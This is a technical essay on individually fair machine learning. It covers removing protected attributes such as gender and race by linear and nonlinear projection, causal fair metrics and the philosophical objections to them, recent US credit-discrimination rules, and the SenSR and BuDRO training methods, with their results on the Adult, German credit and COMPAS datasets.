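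If the protected attribute is on record for everyone, an alternative to the projection is to subtract each group's average from its members' values. Belrose and colleagues show that this equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the data, but it can make the attribute easier to detect. Suppose the "wife" column is 1 for wives and 0 for everyone else, and a third of the women in the data set are wives. After the subtraction, wives have the value 2/3, other women have −1/3 and men have 0, so any value other than 0 identifies a woman. An unmarried woman and an unmarried man both had 0 before and now differ by 1/3.

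He and colleagues observed a similar effect with chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, which they converted into lists of numbers with an image model. They wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, because that reveals past treatment. After they applied a method that subtracts the part of the data explained by the attribute, a neural network could detect the tube more easily among patients with the same diagnosis than it could in the original data. A projection, however, applies the same transformation to everybody, so it can't add information about the attribute.

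### Nonlinear traces

Suppose one group consists of people at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other of people at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no mean difference to remove, and logistic regression predicts group membership no better than chance. But a decision tree could separate the groups by checking the sign of each coordinate, because the signs match in one group and differ in the other.

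How much protected information remains depends on which direction is projected out. Projecting out (1, 0) makes the two groups identical. Projecting out (1, 1) collapses the first group to the origin but does not move the second, so the groups are still perfectly distinguishable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with two points in each group, where a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE.

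Real data contain such traces as well. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) provides the best-known evidence, from the word embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased by removing a gender direction from neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words originally most associated with each gender and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier with curved boundaries on 1,000 words, and it classified 88.88 per cent of 4,000 others correctly, down from 98.25 per cent before debiasing.

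Gonen and Goldberg's results show that removing one hand-picked gender direction left most of the information in place, but they don't show that the remaining information was nonlinear. The clustering algorithm, k-means, separates two clusters by a flat boundary halfway between their centres, so a linear classifier could have matched the 92.5 per cent on those words.

Tests that first block linear classifiers give cleaner evidence. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to reduce linear accuracy to 49.3 per cent, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender for 85.0 per cent of the words. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report 81.6 per cent after mean projection. The type of curved classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used, however, did no better than chance after INLP, so Ravfogel and colleagues might have concluded that gender was gone if they had tried only that one.

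He and colleagues found the same contrast in images of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They measured leakage by the AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random person with the attribute than to a random person without it, so 0.5 means guessing. After LEACE, linear predictors averaged 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, depending on the image model, and neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. On the data used to fit LEACE, the linear predictor scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem implies, so a modeler who ran only that check would have seen no leak.

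A neural network or a set of boosted trees may therefore be able to infer gender from differences that the fair metric counts in full. Less information about gender probably remains in a table with a few dozen columns than in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, but that depends on the data. For example, occupation and working hours together may reveal more about gender than either does alone.

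### Can nonlinear methods do better?

Several methods try to remove nonlinear traces. Kernel methods apply a fixed nonlinear transformation to the data, then erase the attribute linearly in the transformed space. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) that this only blocks predictors that are linear in that space. They also found that a suitable classifier could partly recover the attribute after other nonlinear methods were applied, including some that retrain the underlying language model.

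Their own method, Obliviator, trains a sequence of neural networks that gradually transform the data. Each one reduces a general measure of statistical dependence between the data and the attribute while trying to preserve the information the task requires. In their tests, it protected the attribute against nonlinear classifiers and kept more task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure, but stronger erasure still reduced accuracy. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a projection method, in which keeping fewer dimensions makes the attribute harder to recover.

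Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They reason that erasing information should be at least as hard as finding it, and that an attribute could in principle be present in the data as an encrypted message. Obliviator's results don't refute this, because a classifier that wasn't tested might still succeed. But the conjecture concerns the worst case, and loan applications don't contain gender in encrypted form. In practice, the more relevant limit is how much useful information one is willing to lose.

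A metric could use these methods by transforming each person's data and then measuring Euclidean distance, but it would no longer have a short list of directions that a regulator could read. For example, *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradient of a neural network instead of a linear classifier's coefficients. The direction it removes differs from one data point to the next, so there is no single protected subspace. For tables of personal records, it seems reasonable to start with mean projection and turn to a nonlinear method only if a strong nonlinear classifier can still predict the attribute.

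### Subgroups and combinations of attributes

Averages can be equal over a whole population and still differ within parts of it. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, a linear classifier may be unable to predict gender across biographies from many professions, yet succeed among nurses alone. In some experiments, they therefore fitted each round's classifier to biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.

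This kind of leak is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women have high incomes, and a linear score is on average 1 point higher for people with high incomes. If gender made no other difference, men would score 0.2 points higher on average. A projection that equalises the averages has to cancel this gap, for instance by giving women scores 0.2 points higher than men with the same income level. Gender then becomes linearly predictable within each income level. He et al. proved more generally that when an attribute and an outcome are related, no transformation can block linear prediction of the attribute both overall and within each outcome class unless it also removes the linear signal about the outcome. On the chest X-rays after LEACE, a linear predictor given the diagnosis still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.61 among patients with the same diagnosis,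 and the strongest predictor they tried reached 0.77.

Combinations of protected attributes raise a related problem. Imagine a column that is 1 for white women and nonwhite men and 0 for everyone else, with all four groups equally common. The column's average is one half for women, men, white people and nonwhite people, so neither mean projection nor a regression for gender or race would remove it. But anyone who knows a person's gender could use the column to determine their race. A model could also use it to treat nonwhite women and white men worse than everyone else.

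The remedy is to treat the combination as one attribute with four classes and remove the three directions along which their averages differ. The number of directions grows quickly with more attributes. Two genders, five racial categories and two age bands make 20 groups and up to 19 directions, while the COMPAS encoding of Vargo and colleagues has only seven features. The smallest groups may also have too few members for reliable averages. A modeler will usually have to choose the combinations that matter most, for example those with a history of discrimination against them.

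### Attributes nobody listed

These methods remove only the attributes they are given. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* states that its method is for developers who know which concept they need to erase, and notes that what counts as sensitive varies between cultures and legal systems. If nobody lists disability or religion, the metric still counts differences in other columns that correlate with them.

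Projecting out gender and race does little to protect other attributes. The Adult metric removes three of 41 dimensions. If the difference between the averages of two religious groups pointed in a random direction, it would keep about 93 per cent of its squared length. The protection is greater only if the unlisted attribute shifts the features in much the same way as a listed one. Learning directions from groups of comparable items, as FACE does, may capture some unlisted attributes.

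A missing attribute is also harder to notice than a badly fitted direction. A modeler can check for leftover gender information by trying to predict gender from the projected data, but the same check for religion requires records of religion, which many organisations do not have and may not be allowed to collect.

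## When the removed directions carry relevant information

A projection that leaves some protected information behind can also remove information needed for a decision. In the six-feature example, take the proxy w = (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 2), which gives working hours twice the weight of "husband" or "wife". Even between two unmarried men, a difference of one standard deviation in hours (12 hours a week) then counts as only 0.58 instead of 1. A husband who works 24 hours a week more than a wife with the same education is at distance 0 from her, because their difference in the last four columns is exactly w. If hours affect the ability to repay a loan, few lenders would consider these two people comparable.

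### When removal costs accuracy

Projection can shorten the distance between two records without losing information, because a model trained on the projected data can make up for a shrunken column with a larger coefficient. The model can recover an unmarried person's hours exactly, since the projected record still shows whether somebody is married. But it can't distinguish a husband from a wife who works 24 fewer hours.

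In *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) give a formula for the cost. Let f*(x) be the best possible prediction from all the features. The best prediction from the projected features has an average squared error of

noise + average variance of f*(x) among people with the same projected record

The noise is there with or without the projection. The second term is the error that the projection adds, and it is zero only if people with identical projected records also have the same best prediction from their full records.

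Suppose two uncorrelated features each have variance 1, and we project out the first feature's direction, (1, 0). If the outcome depends only on the second feature, the mean squared error of the best linear prediction doesn't increase. If the outcome depends on 0.8 times the first feature plus 0.6 times the second, the error increases by 0.8², or 0.64. The increase is smaller if the features are correlated, because the second feature helps predict the first. With a correlation of 0.9, the increase is 0.12.

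A linear model must lose some accuracy if the groups' outcomes differ and the projection removes the whole difference between the group averages. The model then gives both groups the same average prediction. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of an equally large group repay their loans, that average is off by 0.1 for each group or by more for one of them. The mean squared error is therefore at least 0.01 above the best possible, which is small compared with the 0.25 from predicting 50 per cent for everybody.

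### Adding shared directions back

Shi and colleagues look for a compromise between removing everything related to the protected attribute and removing nothing. They use sufficient dimension reduction, a family of statistical methods that find the few combinations of features containing everything the features reveal about some quantity. Applied to the outcome, this gives a target subspace. Applied to the protected attribute, it gives their version of the protected subspace. If the two are at right angles, removing the protected subspace costs no accuracy. If they overlap, the procedure is:

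1. Estimate both subspaces and the directions they share.
2. Project out the protected subspace, and keep the remaining directions that help to predict the outcome.
3. Add the shared directions back one at a time, starting with those most informative about both the outcome and the attribute.
4. Train a model after each addition. Among the models that keep at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy, choose the one with the smallest gap between groups.

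The paper proves that restoring a shared direction never increases the loss in accuracy. It also states that the loss reaches zero once all shared directions are restored, but this requires a further condition. The claim holds if the unshared parts of the two subspaces are at right angles. In the example above, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are not parallel, so the lines they span share no direction and there is nothing to restore, yet the loss from removing (1, 0) is still 0.64.

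Their fairness theorem uses distance covariance, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent. According to the theorem, predictions are independent of the protected attribute when no shared direction has been added back. They assert this in the proof without deriving it, and the earlier example of spending and income contradicts it. In that example, everything the features reveal about the group lies along (5, −3), but after that direction is removed, (3, 5) still identifies the group for 66 per cent of people. If the outcome depends only on (3, 5), removing (5, −3) does not reduce accuracy, and the predictions still reveal the group. The theorem would be right if the kept combinations of features were independent of the removed ones.

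In simulations with ten features, the target and protected subspaces each had eight dimensions and shared six. As Shi and colleagues added shared directions, overall error fell but the gap in error between groups grew. The same pattern appeared in a test that violated the method's linear assumptions.

The method was also tested on the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, and on records of a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns. The task for the bank data is to predict who will open a deposit account, and the protected attribute is whether a person is over or under 25. The gap in this table is the difference between the groups' average predictions, in percentage points.

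| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | Bank accuracy | Bank gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.9% | 17.4 | 91.2% | 6.7 |
| INLP, 100 rounds | 68.3% | 4.2 | 70.1% | 0.9 |
| Shi and colleagues | 76.9% | 3.8 | 89.7% | 0.5 |
| Always guessing the commoner outcome | about 75% | 0 | about 88% | 0 |

Their method was more accurate than the seven other fairness methods they tested, but this means little because it barely beats a constant guess on Adult (see the last row, which is not in their comparison). Its accuracy is also only 91 per cent of the original, below the 95 per cent their rule requires. INLP does worse than a constant guess on both data sets, perhaps because 100 rounds can remove every dimension of a small table. Returning shared directions one by one is sensible, and it lets a modeler inspect each direction before allowing it back, but these results don't show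 that it achieves a good compromise on real data.

### Projecting at an angle

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, a method that uses an oblique projection to try to protect task-relevant information without restoring any removed direction. Orthogonal and oblique projections both move each point along the removed direction. An orthogonal projection stops at the space perpendicular to that direction, while an oblique projection stops at a tilted space that the modeler can choose.

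Let a be the list of covariances between the features and the protected attribute, and t the list of covariances between the features and the outcome. SPLICE requires

Pa = 0 and Pt = t

and, among the projections that satisfy both, picks the one that changes the data least. LEACE imposes only the condition on a. No projection can satisfy both conditions if a and t are parallel.

Suppose a = (1, 0) and t = (0.8, 0.6). The orthogonal projection turns a point (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), so t shrinks to (0, 0.6). The oblique projection turns the point into (4/3 × x₂, x₂), which leaves t unchanged. But both results depend only on x₂, so the oblique projection keeps no information about x₁ either. Holstege and colleagues proved more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear model retrained without a penalty makes the same predictions after either one.

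SPLICE can therefore help only when the model is retrained with a penalty or not retrained at all. In a test with a penalty, Holstege and colleagues removed gender from biographies and predicted who was a professor. SPLICE was more accurate than LEACE when gender and profession were strongly correlated in the training data. They also applied SPLICE to Llama models without retraining them, to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in a profession's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE, so SPLICE amplified the factual signal instead of just preserving it.

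The method can increase the distance between people whom a fair metric should keep close. Suppose a points along the proxy w from the start of this section and t points along working hours. A standard deviation of hours then counts in full again. But the difference between a husband and a wife who work the same hours equals w minus two standard deviations of hours. The projection removes w and keeps the hours term, so the couple end up 2 apart, whereas deleting only the gender column would have left them 1.41 apart.

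### What correlation cannot settle

All these methods work from correlations, and a correlation can't show whether a difference is legitimate. Suppose women in a data set work eight hours a week less than men on average. Employers may have refused them longer hours, or the data may include many women from an industry where everyone works part-time. The data could be identical in both cases, and the projection would then be identical too.

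A causal model distinguishes the two. Each feature has an equation that computes it from its causes and an unobserved background term. *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2023) uses such models to define a causal fair metric. Every person has counterfactual twins, the people they would have been with a different protected attribute and the same background terms. The metric must put twins at distance 0 and change continuously as the other background terms change.

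For example, let hours = 40 − 8 × gender + u, where gender is 1 for a woman and u is the background term. A woman who works 34 hours has u = 2, so her male twin works 42 hours. The causal metric puts the two at distance 0, but it puts two men who work 34 and 42 hours at distance 8. A projection that removed both the gender and hours directions would put all three people at distance 0. In this linear case, the causal metric is an oblique projection that drops the gender column and replaces hours with hours + 8 × gender. If gender did not affect hours, the woman's twin would also work 34 hours and the metric would leave hours unchanged.

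This approach depends on assumed causal equations. Ehyaei and colleagues describe two causal models that produce the same data and would give the same results in every possible experiment, yet assign the same person different twins. They conclude that if the protected attribute affects any other feature, no amount of data is enough to identify the metric without the true equations. Their models also assume that the background terms are independent, which rules out hidden common causes.

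One workaround is to train a neural network on pairs of people labelled with either their exact distance or just "close" or "not close". On the Adult dataset, with a strict threshold for closeness, the network classified 95 per cent of pairs correctly when trained on exact distances and 82 per cent when trained on the simpler labels. However, those labels came from an assumed causal model, so the test shows that a network can learn a known metric, not that the metric is right. Human judges would have to estimate what a woman's working hours would have been had she been born a man, which seems harder than judging whether two applicants are comparable.

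Even a correct causal model doesn't settle the moral question of whether the lender or the applicant should bear the cost of discrimination. A lender might accept that discrimination reduced a woman's working hours and still argue that her lower income makes the loan riskier.

### The circularity objection

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that choosing a metric always requires this kind of moral judgment first. Two universities might use models to choose students likely to succeed. One model might rank white applicants higher because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other might add points to black applicants' scores on the SAT admissions test to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university can construct a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. Similarity alone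 doesn't determine which metric is fair, so Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness without circularity.

*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that defining a fair metric seems to require solving a non-trivial fairness problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people can reasonably hold different theories of what it is. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies an old objection from legal philosophy, that "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone specifies what makes cases alike.

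The defenders can accept most of this. If a metric only has to encode what people already agree on, as Mukherjee and colleagues propose, it can be useful without defining fairness. People may agree on a few hundred comparisons, which the metric then extends to millions of applicants. Fleisher calls a similar reply promising, namely that the metric aggregates earlier judgments and helps to find violations of them.

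This reply works well for a metric that removes differences between names on a list, where the names should not affect a sentiment score. It is weaker for a metric that removes a proxy direction fitted by regression, because people can agree that gender should not count without agreeing that being a husband offsets 24 hours of work. A modeler who relies on the reply should show people some pairs that the finished metric puts at distance 0 and ask whether the two members of each pair are comparable.

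Fleisher also objects that when a metric is learned from human judgments, averaging many people's answers removes random errors but not a prejudice that most of them share. He further objects that some values may have no common scale. An admissions committee may be unable to choose between Bridget, who volunteers, and Claire, who wins science prizes, and still be undecided after Claire gains 20 points on the SAT. If being undecided means that both are equally far from the ideal applicant, Claire must be as far away as Bridget both before and after the gain, which is impossible because the gain brings her closer. But an undecided committee may simply not know the distances, or may think that a range of distances is acceptable. The example seems to me to count against reading much into exact distances rather than against using a metric at all.

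The projection method also limits which moral views a metric can represent. Because the method removes the race indicator, a black applicant and a white applicant who both scored 1250 on the SAT are the same distance from a white applicant who scored 1400. Fleisher objects that the method of Yurochkin and colleagues therefore can't count affirmative action as fair. A causal metric could, if its equations attributed the 150-point gap to racism.

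### Lending law in the United States

In *Black Loans Matter*, Weber, Botros and colleagues (2020) at IBM and the bank Wells Fargo argue that lenders should adopt individual fairness, because the group averages banks usually check can hide unfair treatment. In their invented example, a lender accepts 80 per cent of one type of black applicant at 10 per cent interest and 20 per cent of another type at 30 per cent interest. It accepts 60 per cent of white applicants of the first type at 25 per cent interest and 40 per cent of the second type at 15 per cent interest. If all four sets of applicants are equally large, the averages for black and white applicants are identical.

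Weber and colleagues also think the method fits how banks work. To stop developers from gaming fairness checks, banks separate the people who build models from those who assess their risks. The risk department could build the fair metric and test the finished model, while the developers train the model without seeing anyone's race. Weber and colleagues write that the metric does not explicitly expose protected attributes or their proxies. With the projection method, though, developers can recover the protected subspace from the matrix S, because it consists of the directions that S sends to zero. If there is a single proxy for race, developers can use that proxy's direction to rank applicants by predicted race.

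Outside mortgages, banks generally may not collect applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has described in its guidance. A proxy direction fitted to these estimates will probably give too much weight to neighbourhood features, because the address helped to produce the estimate. The projection may then remove local information relevant to credit.

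The main federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, prohibits credit discrimination based on race, sex, marital status, age and several other characteristics. "Husband" and "wife" therefore record a protected attribute, marital status, as well as being proxies for gender. When Weber and colleagues wrote, a lender could break the rules through disparate treatment, which is treating somebody differently because of a protected characteristic, or through disparate impact, which is a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. A lender could defend such a policy by showing a legitimate business need that no less harmful policy would meet equally well. This gave lenders a reason to look for models that were just as accurate but less unequal, and projecting out proxies is one way to find them.

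On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which states that the act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. Regulators had held since 1977 that it did, relying on reports that Congress wrote when it amended the act. The CFPB argues that the act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has found in other discrimination laws. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question for this act, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Its article, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), gives 21 July 2026 as the date the rule takes effect.

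Disparate impact still matters for mortgages, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the new rule does not change that act or state laws. For credit cards and car loans, however, federal credit rules now give lenders much less reason to remove proxies that nobody chose in order to discriminate.

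Deliberately using proxies is still illegal. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer group NCLC, quotes new commentary that covers neutral criteria a lender designs or applies to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. It is uncertain how this applies to a metric fitted with data on race. A lender could argue that the projection treats every applicant's record the same way and that the finished model doesn't use race. A challenger could reply that the lender chose the projection to change the results for particular racial groups.

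A causal metric that credits women with eight extra hours looks much riskier, because it explicitly adjusts records by sex. Lenders who wanted to correct past disadvantages could previously set up special credit programmes for groups that ordinary standards exclude. The 2026 rule restricts that option too. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies.

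## Training a model with the metric

A fair metric can be used to train a model in two ways. Projection preprocessing replaces every record x with (I − P)x and then trains an ordinary model. The alternative keeps the original records but changes the training to penalize the model for treating comparable people differently.

Projection is simpler, and any model trained on the projected records gives the same prediction to two people at distance 0, because their projected records are identical. But projection does much less for people who are close but not at distance 0, because ordinary training sets no limit on L, the constant in the individual fairness condition. In the six-feature example, a husband and an otherwise identical wife are still 0.47 apart after the projection, so a model can give them very different predictions if that fits the data better.

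### SenSR: training on the worst comparable record

Yurochkin and colleagues use the metric in a training method they call SenSR, short for Sensitive Subspace Robustness. It imitates correspondence studies, in which researchers change the names on job applications and see whether employers respond differently. In a famous American study that *SenSeI* describes, applications with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. SenSR makes similar changes to the training records, but it looks for the changes that hurt the model's performance most. Each round has four steps:

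1. Draw a batch of training examples, each with features xᵢ and a label yᵢ.
2. For each example, search for the point x that maximises loss(x, yᵢ) − λ d(x, xᵢ)², where λ is the price of distance. The label stays the same.
3. Raise λ if the average squared distance of these moves exceeds a budget ε, and lower it if the average is below ε.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its loss at the points found in step 2, instead of at the original examples.

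Moves inside the protected subspace have distance 0. For example, in the six-feature example, where the proxy is w = (0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 1), subtracting half of w from a high-earning husband's features and switching the gender column turns him into a wife who works six hours a week less. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so if the model gives him an 80 per cent chance of a high income and her only 60 per cent, the move raises the loss from 0.22 to 0.51.

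A wife who works the same hours is at a squared distance of 0.22 from him, so with λ = 2 the penalty is 0.44. The search would select her only if the model gave her less than about a 38 per cent chance of a high income. The model then trains on the record of whichever wife the search selects, with his label, "high income".

The published program searches first inside the protected subspace and then in all directions. For the Adult income data, the first stage uses a step size of 10, although the gender column contains only 0 and 1. The model therefore trains partly on records that no person could have. Yurochkin and colleagues report that too small a step size can leave the unfairness in place, while a large one does not seem to hurt. The second stage has a much smaller budget, with ε = 0.001, so a typical move covers a distance of about 0.03.

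SenSR enforces a slightly different condition from that of Dwork and colleagues. Their inequality compares the outputs for two people, whereas SenSR compares the output for an altered record with the original person's label. The budget also applies to the average move, so the search can move some people a long way if it moves others very little. Using labels matters when comparable people have different ones. If a husband has the label "high income" and a comparable wife has "low income", the search can put each label on the other's record. No model can then do well on both, so the best it can do is give both people an intermediate score.

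### What SenSR adds for a linear model

For a linear model, we can separate the effect of the free moves from that of the moves that cost something. Let the score be θ · x + b, where θ contains the weights, and let the label y be 1 or −1. The logistic loss falls as y times the score rises. Moving a record by −t y Pθ is free for every t, because Pθ lies in the protected subspace. The move lowers y times the score by t‖Pθ‖², so if Pθ is not zero, a large enough t makes the loss as large as one likes. The worst-case loss can stay finite only if

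Pθ = 0

So θ lies in the residual space. Then θ · x = θ · (I − P)x, so the model gives the original record and the projected one the same score. The free moves therefore have the same effect as projecting the data before training.

What SenSR adds comes from the moves that cost something. Moving a record by a distance r in the worst direction lowers y times the score by r‖θ‖. When ε is small, spending the whole budget in the most damaging way raises the average loss by about

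√ε × ‖θ‖ × (root mean square of q)

where q is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for each person. SenSR therefore adds a penalty on the length of the weight vector, much as ridge regression does.

The length of the weight vector θ matters because the scores of two people differ by at most ‖θ‖ times their fair distance. The husband and wife are 0.47 apart, so their predicted probabilities can differ by up to 0.74 if the length is 8, but only by up to 0.12 if it is 1. Projection allows either length, while SenSR favours the shorter one.

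This penalty applies equally to every direction in the residual space, so it discourages a large weight on education as much as one on the husband-wife remainder. It will therefore probably reduce accuracy somewhat, even when the metric is good.

A neural network is nonlinear, so the argument does not carry over exactly. Varying the network's output along the projected-out directions can still only raise the worst-case loss, so an ideal network would also depend only on the projected record. In practice, the search doesn't always find the worst point, and the trained network can still depend somewhat on gender and race.

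### BuDRO: boosted trees

The search in SenSR follows the slope of the loss, so it needs a model whose output changes smoothly with the features. A decision tree's output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold and is constant otherwise. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide the search. This is a serious limitation because boosted trees are among the most popular models for tables of personal records.

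*Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* gets around the problem with a method called BuDRO, which searches only among the people in the training data. It needs two tables. One contains the fair distance C between every pair of people. The other contains the loss R that the current model would have if person j's label belonged to person i's features. For a given price η, BuDRO matches each person j with the person i who maximises

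Rᵢⱼ − η Cᵢⱼ

and chooses η so that the moves stay close to the budget. It then fits the next tree to the matched people's features with the original people's labels, and repeats. Suppose a high-earning husband is comparable to a wife in the training data whom the model scores low. BuDRO copies his label to her record, and the next tree tries to raise her score.

The method doesn't need a slope, so it works for any model that can train on weighted examples. But it can't detect unfair treatment of kinds of people missing from the data. Vargo and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks with the number of people n at least as fast as 1/n^(1/(2d)), where d is the dimension of the space the data must cover. Halving this bound takes 4 times as many people if d is 1, but 1,024 times if d is 5.

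They suggest that d may be small in practice because few directions are protected, which seems optimistic to me. A training example is a useful match only if it is close in every direction the metric counts, and the German credit dataset has 60 such directions. The one-hot columns make matches somewhat easier to find, since they allow only certain combinations of values.

BuDRO is also slower to train. On Adult, it took about 24 minutes, compared with just over three for ordinary boosted trees, even though it used a graphics processor and fitted fewer trees.

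### How the experiments measure fairness

The experiments test models with measures that do not depend on the fair metric, because testing a model with the metric used to train it would favour SenSR, BuDRO and projection over other methods.

Consistency is the share of people whose predicted class stays the same when a chosen attribute is altered. For spouse consistency, the researchers make two copies of the test data, one in which everyone is a husband and one in which everyone is a wife, and count how many people get the same prediction in both. For gender-and-race consistency, they make four copies, one for each combination of the two recorded genders and two recorded races. A person counts only if all four predictions agree. (The main text of *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* describes consistency as how often predictions change, but its appendix and its numbers use the share that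 stays the same.)

A model that gives everybody the same answer has perfect consistency, so the consistency scores are informative only alongside accuracy. The spouse test changes the relationship columns but not gender or marital status, so some of the altered records are contradictory. For example, it turns unmarried women into "husbands".

The experiments also measure group fairness. For each true class, the gap is the share of one group that the model classifies correctly minus the same share for the other group. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of high-earning men and 60 per cent of high-earning women, and 85 per cent of low-earning men and 95 per cent of low-earning women. The gaps are 0.20 and −0.10. The maximum gap is 0.20, and the root-mean-square gap, which takes both classes into account, is 0.16.

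### Results on Adult

The table shows averages over ten random splits of the Adult data. The gaps are root-mean-square. The networks have one hidden layer of 100 units. Their results come from Yurochkin and colleagues, and the results for trees come from Vargo and colleagues.

| Model and method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender-and-race consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
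| Network, ordinary training | 82.9% | .848 | .865 | .179 | .089 |
| Network, projection | 82.7% | .868 | 1.00 | .145 | .064 |
| Network, adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | .807 | .841 | .082 | .070 |
| Network, SenSR | 78.9% | .934 | .984 | .068 | .055 |
| Trees, ordinary training | 84.4% | .942 | .913 | .166 | .082 |
| Trees, projection | 78.7% | .881 | 1.00 | .069 | .050 |
| Trees, reweighing | 78.4% | .853 | .949 | .093 | .043 |
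| Trees, BuDRO | 81.5% | .944 | .957 | .114 | .072 |

With neural networks, projection barely reduced accuracy but also did little to improve results on the spouse test. Changing "husband" to "wife" changed the ordinary network's prediction for 15.2 per cent of people, and the projected network's for 13.2 per cent. SenSR reduced this to 6.6 per cent and cut the gender gap by more than half, but lowered balanced accuracy by four percentage points. SenSR also did better than projection in the name-sentiment experiment. The published results do not include a version of SenSR with only the free moves, so we can't tell how much each stage of the search contributes to the improvement.

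Projected models score 1.00 on gender-and-race consistency by construction. The four copies of a person differ only in the gender and race columns, and the metric removes both indicator directions. The four records are therefore identical after the projection, so any model gives them the same prediction.

The difference between husband and wife lies only partly in the protected subspace, so the projection leaves some of it in the data. Ordinary training can give this remainder a large weight to make up for the missing gender column. A perfect score on gender-and-race consistency therefore shows only that the projection removed the gender and race columns.

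With boosted trees, BuDRO barely changed spouse consistency, which was .944 compared with .942 for ordinary trees. The standard deviations of .013 and .007 are several times larger than that difference. BuDRO did improve gender-and-race consistency and the gender gap, but balanced accuracy fell by about three points. Even without fairness training, ordinary trees had higher accuracy and spouse consistency than SenSR, although their gender gap was more than twice as large.

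Ordinary trees may have high spouse consistency because they can split directly on the gender column, which the spouse test leaves unchanged. If so, a model could use gender heavily and still pass. This can't be the whole explanation, since the ordinary network also had the gender column and did much worse. But it is a good reason to report both kinds of consistency together.

Projection lowered the trees' balanced accuracy from 84.4 to 78.7 per cent, a much larger drop than the network's. A likely reason is that trees split on one column at a time. Before the projection, "husband" is a yes-or-no column. Afterwards it contains a little of every column that helps to predict gender, so a single threshold no longer separates husbands from everyone else. A network takes weighted sums of all the columns anyway, so it can compensate for the mixing.

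The comparison between BuDRO and ordinary trees is slightly uneven, because Vargo and colleagues chose BuDRO's settings after looking at its accuracy, gender gaps and spouse consistency on earlier splits of the same data, but tuned the ordinary trees for balanced accuracy alone. But they also tried many settings for each method and found that ordinary trees had a large gender gap at every setting. BuDRO matched projection's gender gaps at the same accuracy and had higher spouse consistency.

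Adversarial debiasing and reweighing both aim at group fairness. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and trains the first to prevent this. Reweighing weights the training examples so that group membership and outcome look unrelated. Both methods shrank the gender gap considerably but made predictions less consistent between husbands and wives than ordinary training did, which is why the two kinds of fairness need separate tests.

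### Results on German credit and COMPAS

Vargo and colleagues ran the same comparison on German credit and on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. For German credit, they protected age but measured consistency by changing the personal status feature, which helps predict age. A person's prediction counts as consistent only if it is the same for all five values of that feature.

| Trees | German balanced accuracy | German status consistency | German age gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gender consistency | COMPAS race consistency |
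|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | .920 | .241 | 67.7% | .944 | .981 |
| Projection | 69.8% | .960 | .144 | 67.1% | .873 | 1.000 |
| BuDRO | 71.5% | .974 | .151 | 65.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On German credit, BuDRO and projection both improved on ordinary training in consistency and in the age gap, but it is less clear which of the two is better. Their consistency scores, .974 and .960, differ by about three people in a test set of 200, and the standard deviations are about twice as large as that difference. BuDRO's balanced accuracy was 1.7 points higher, which is also within the variation between splits.

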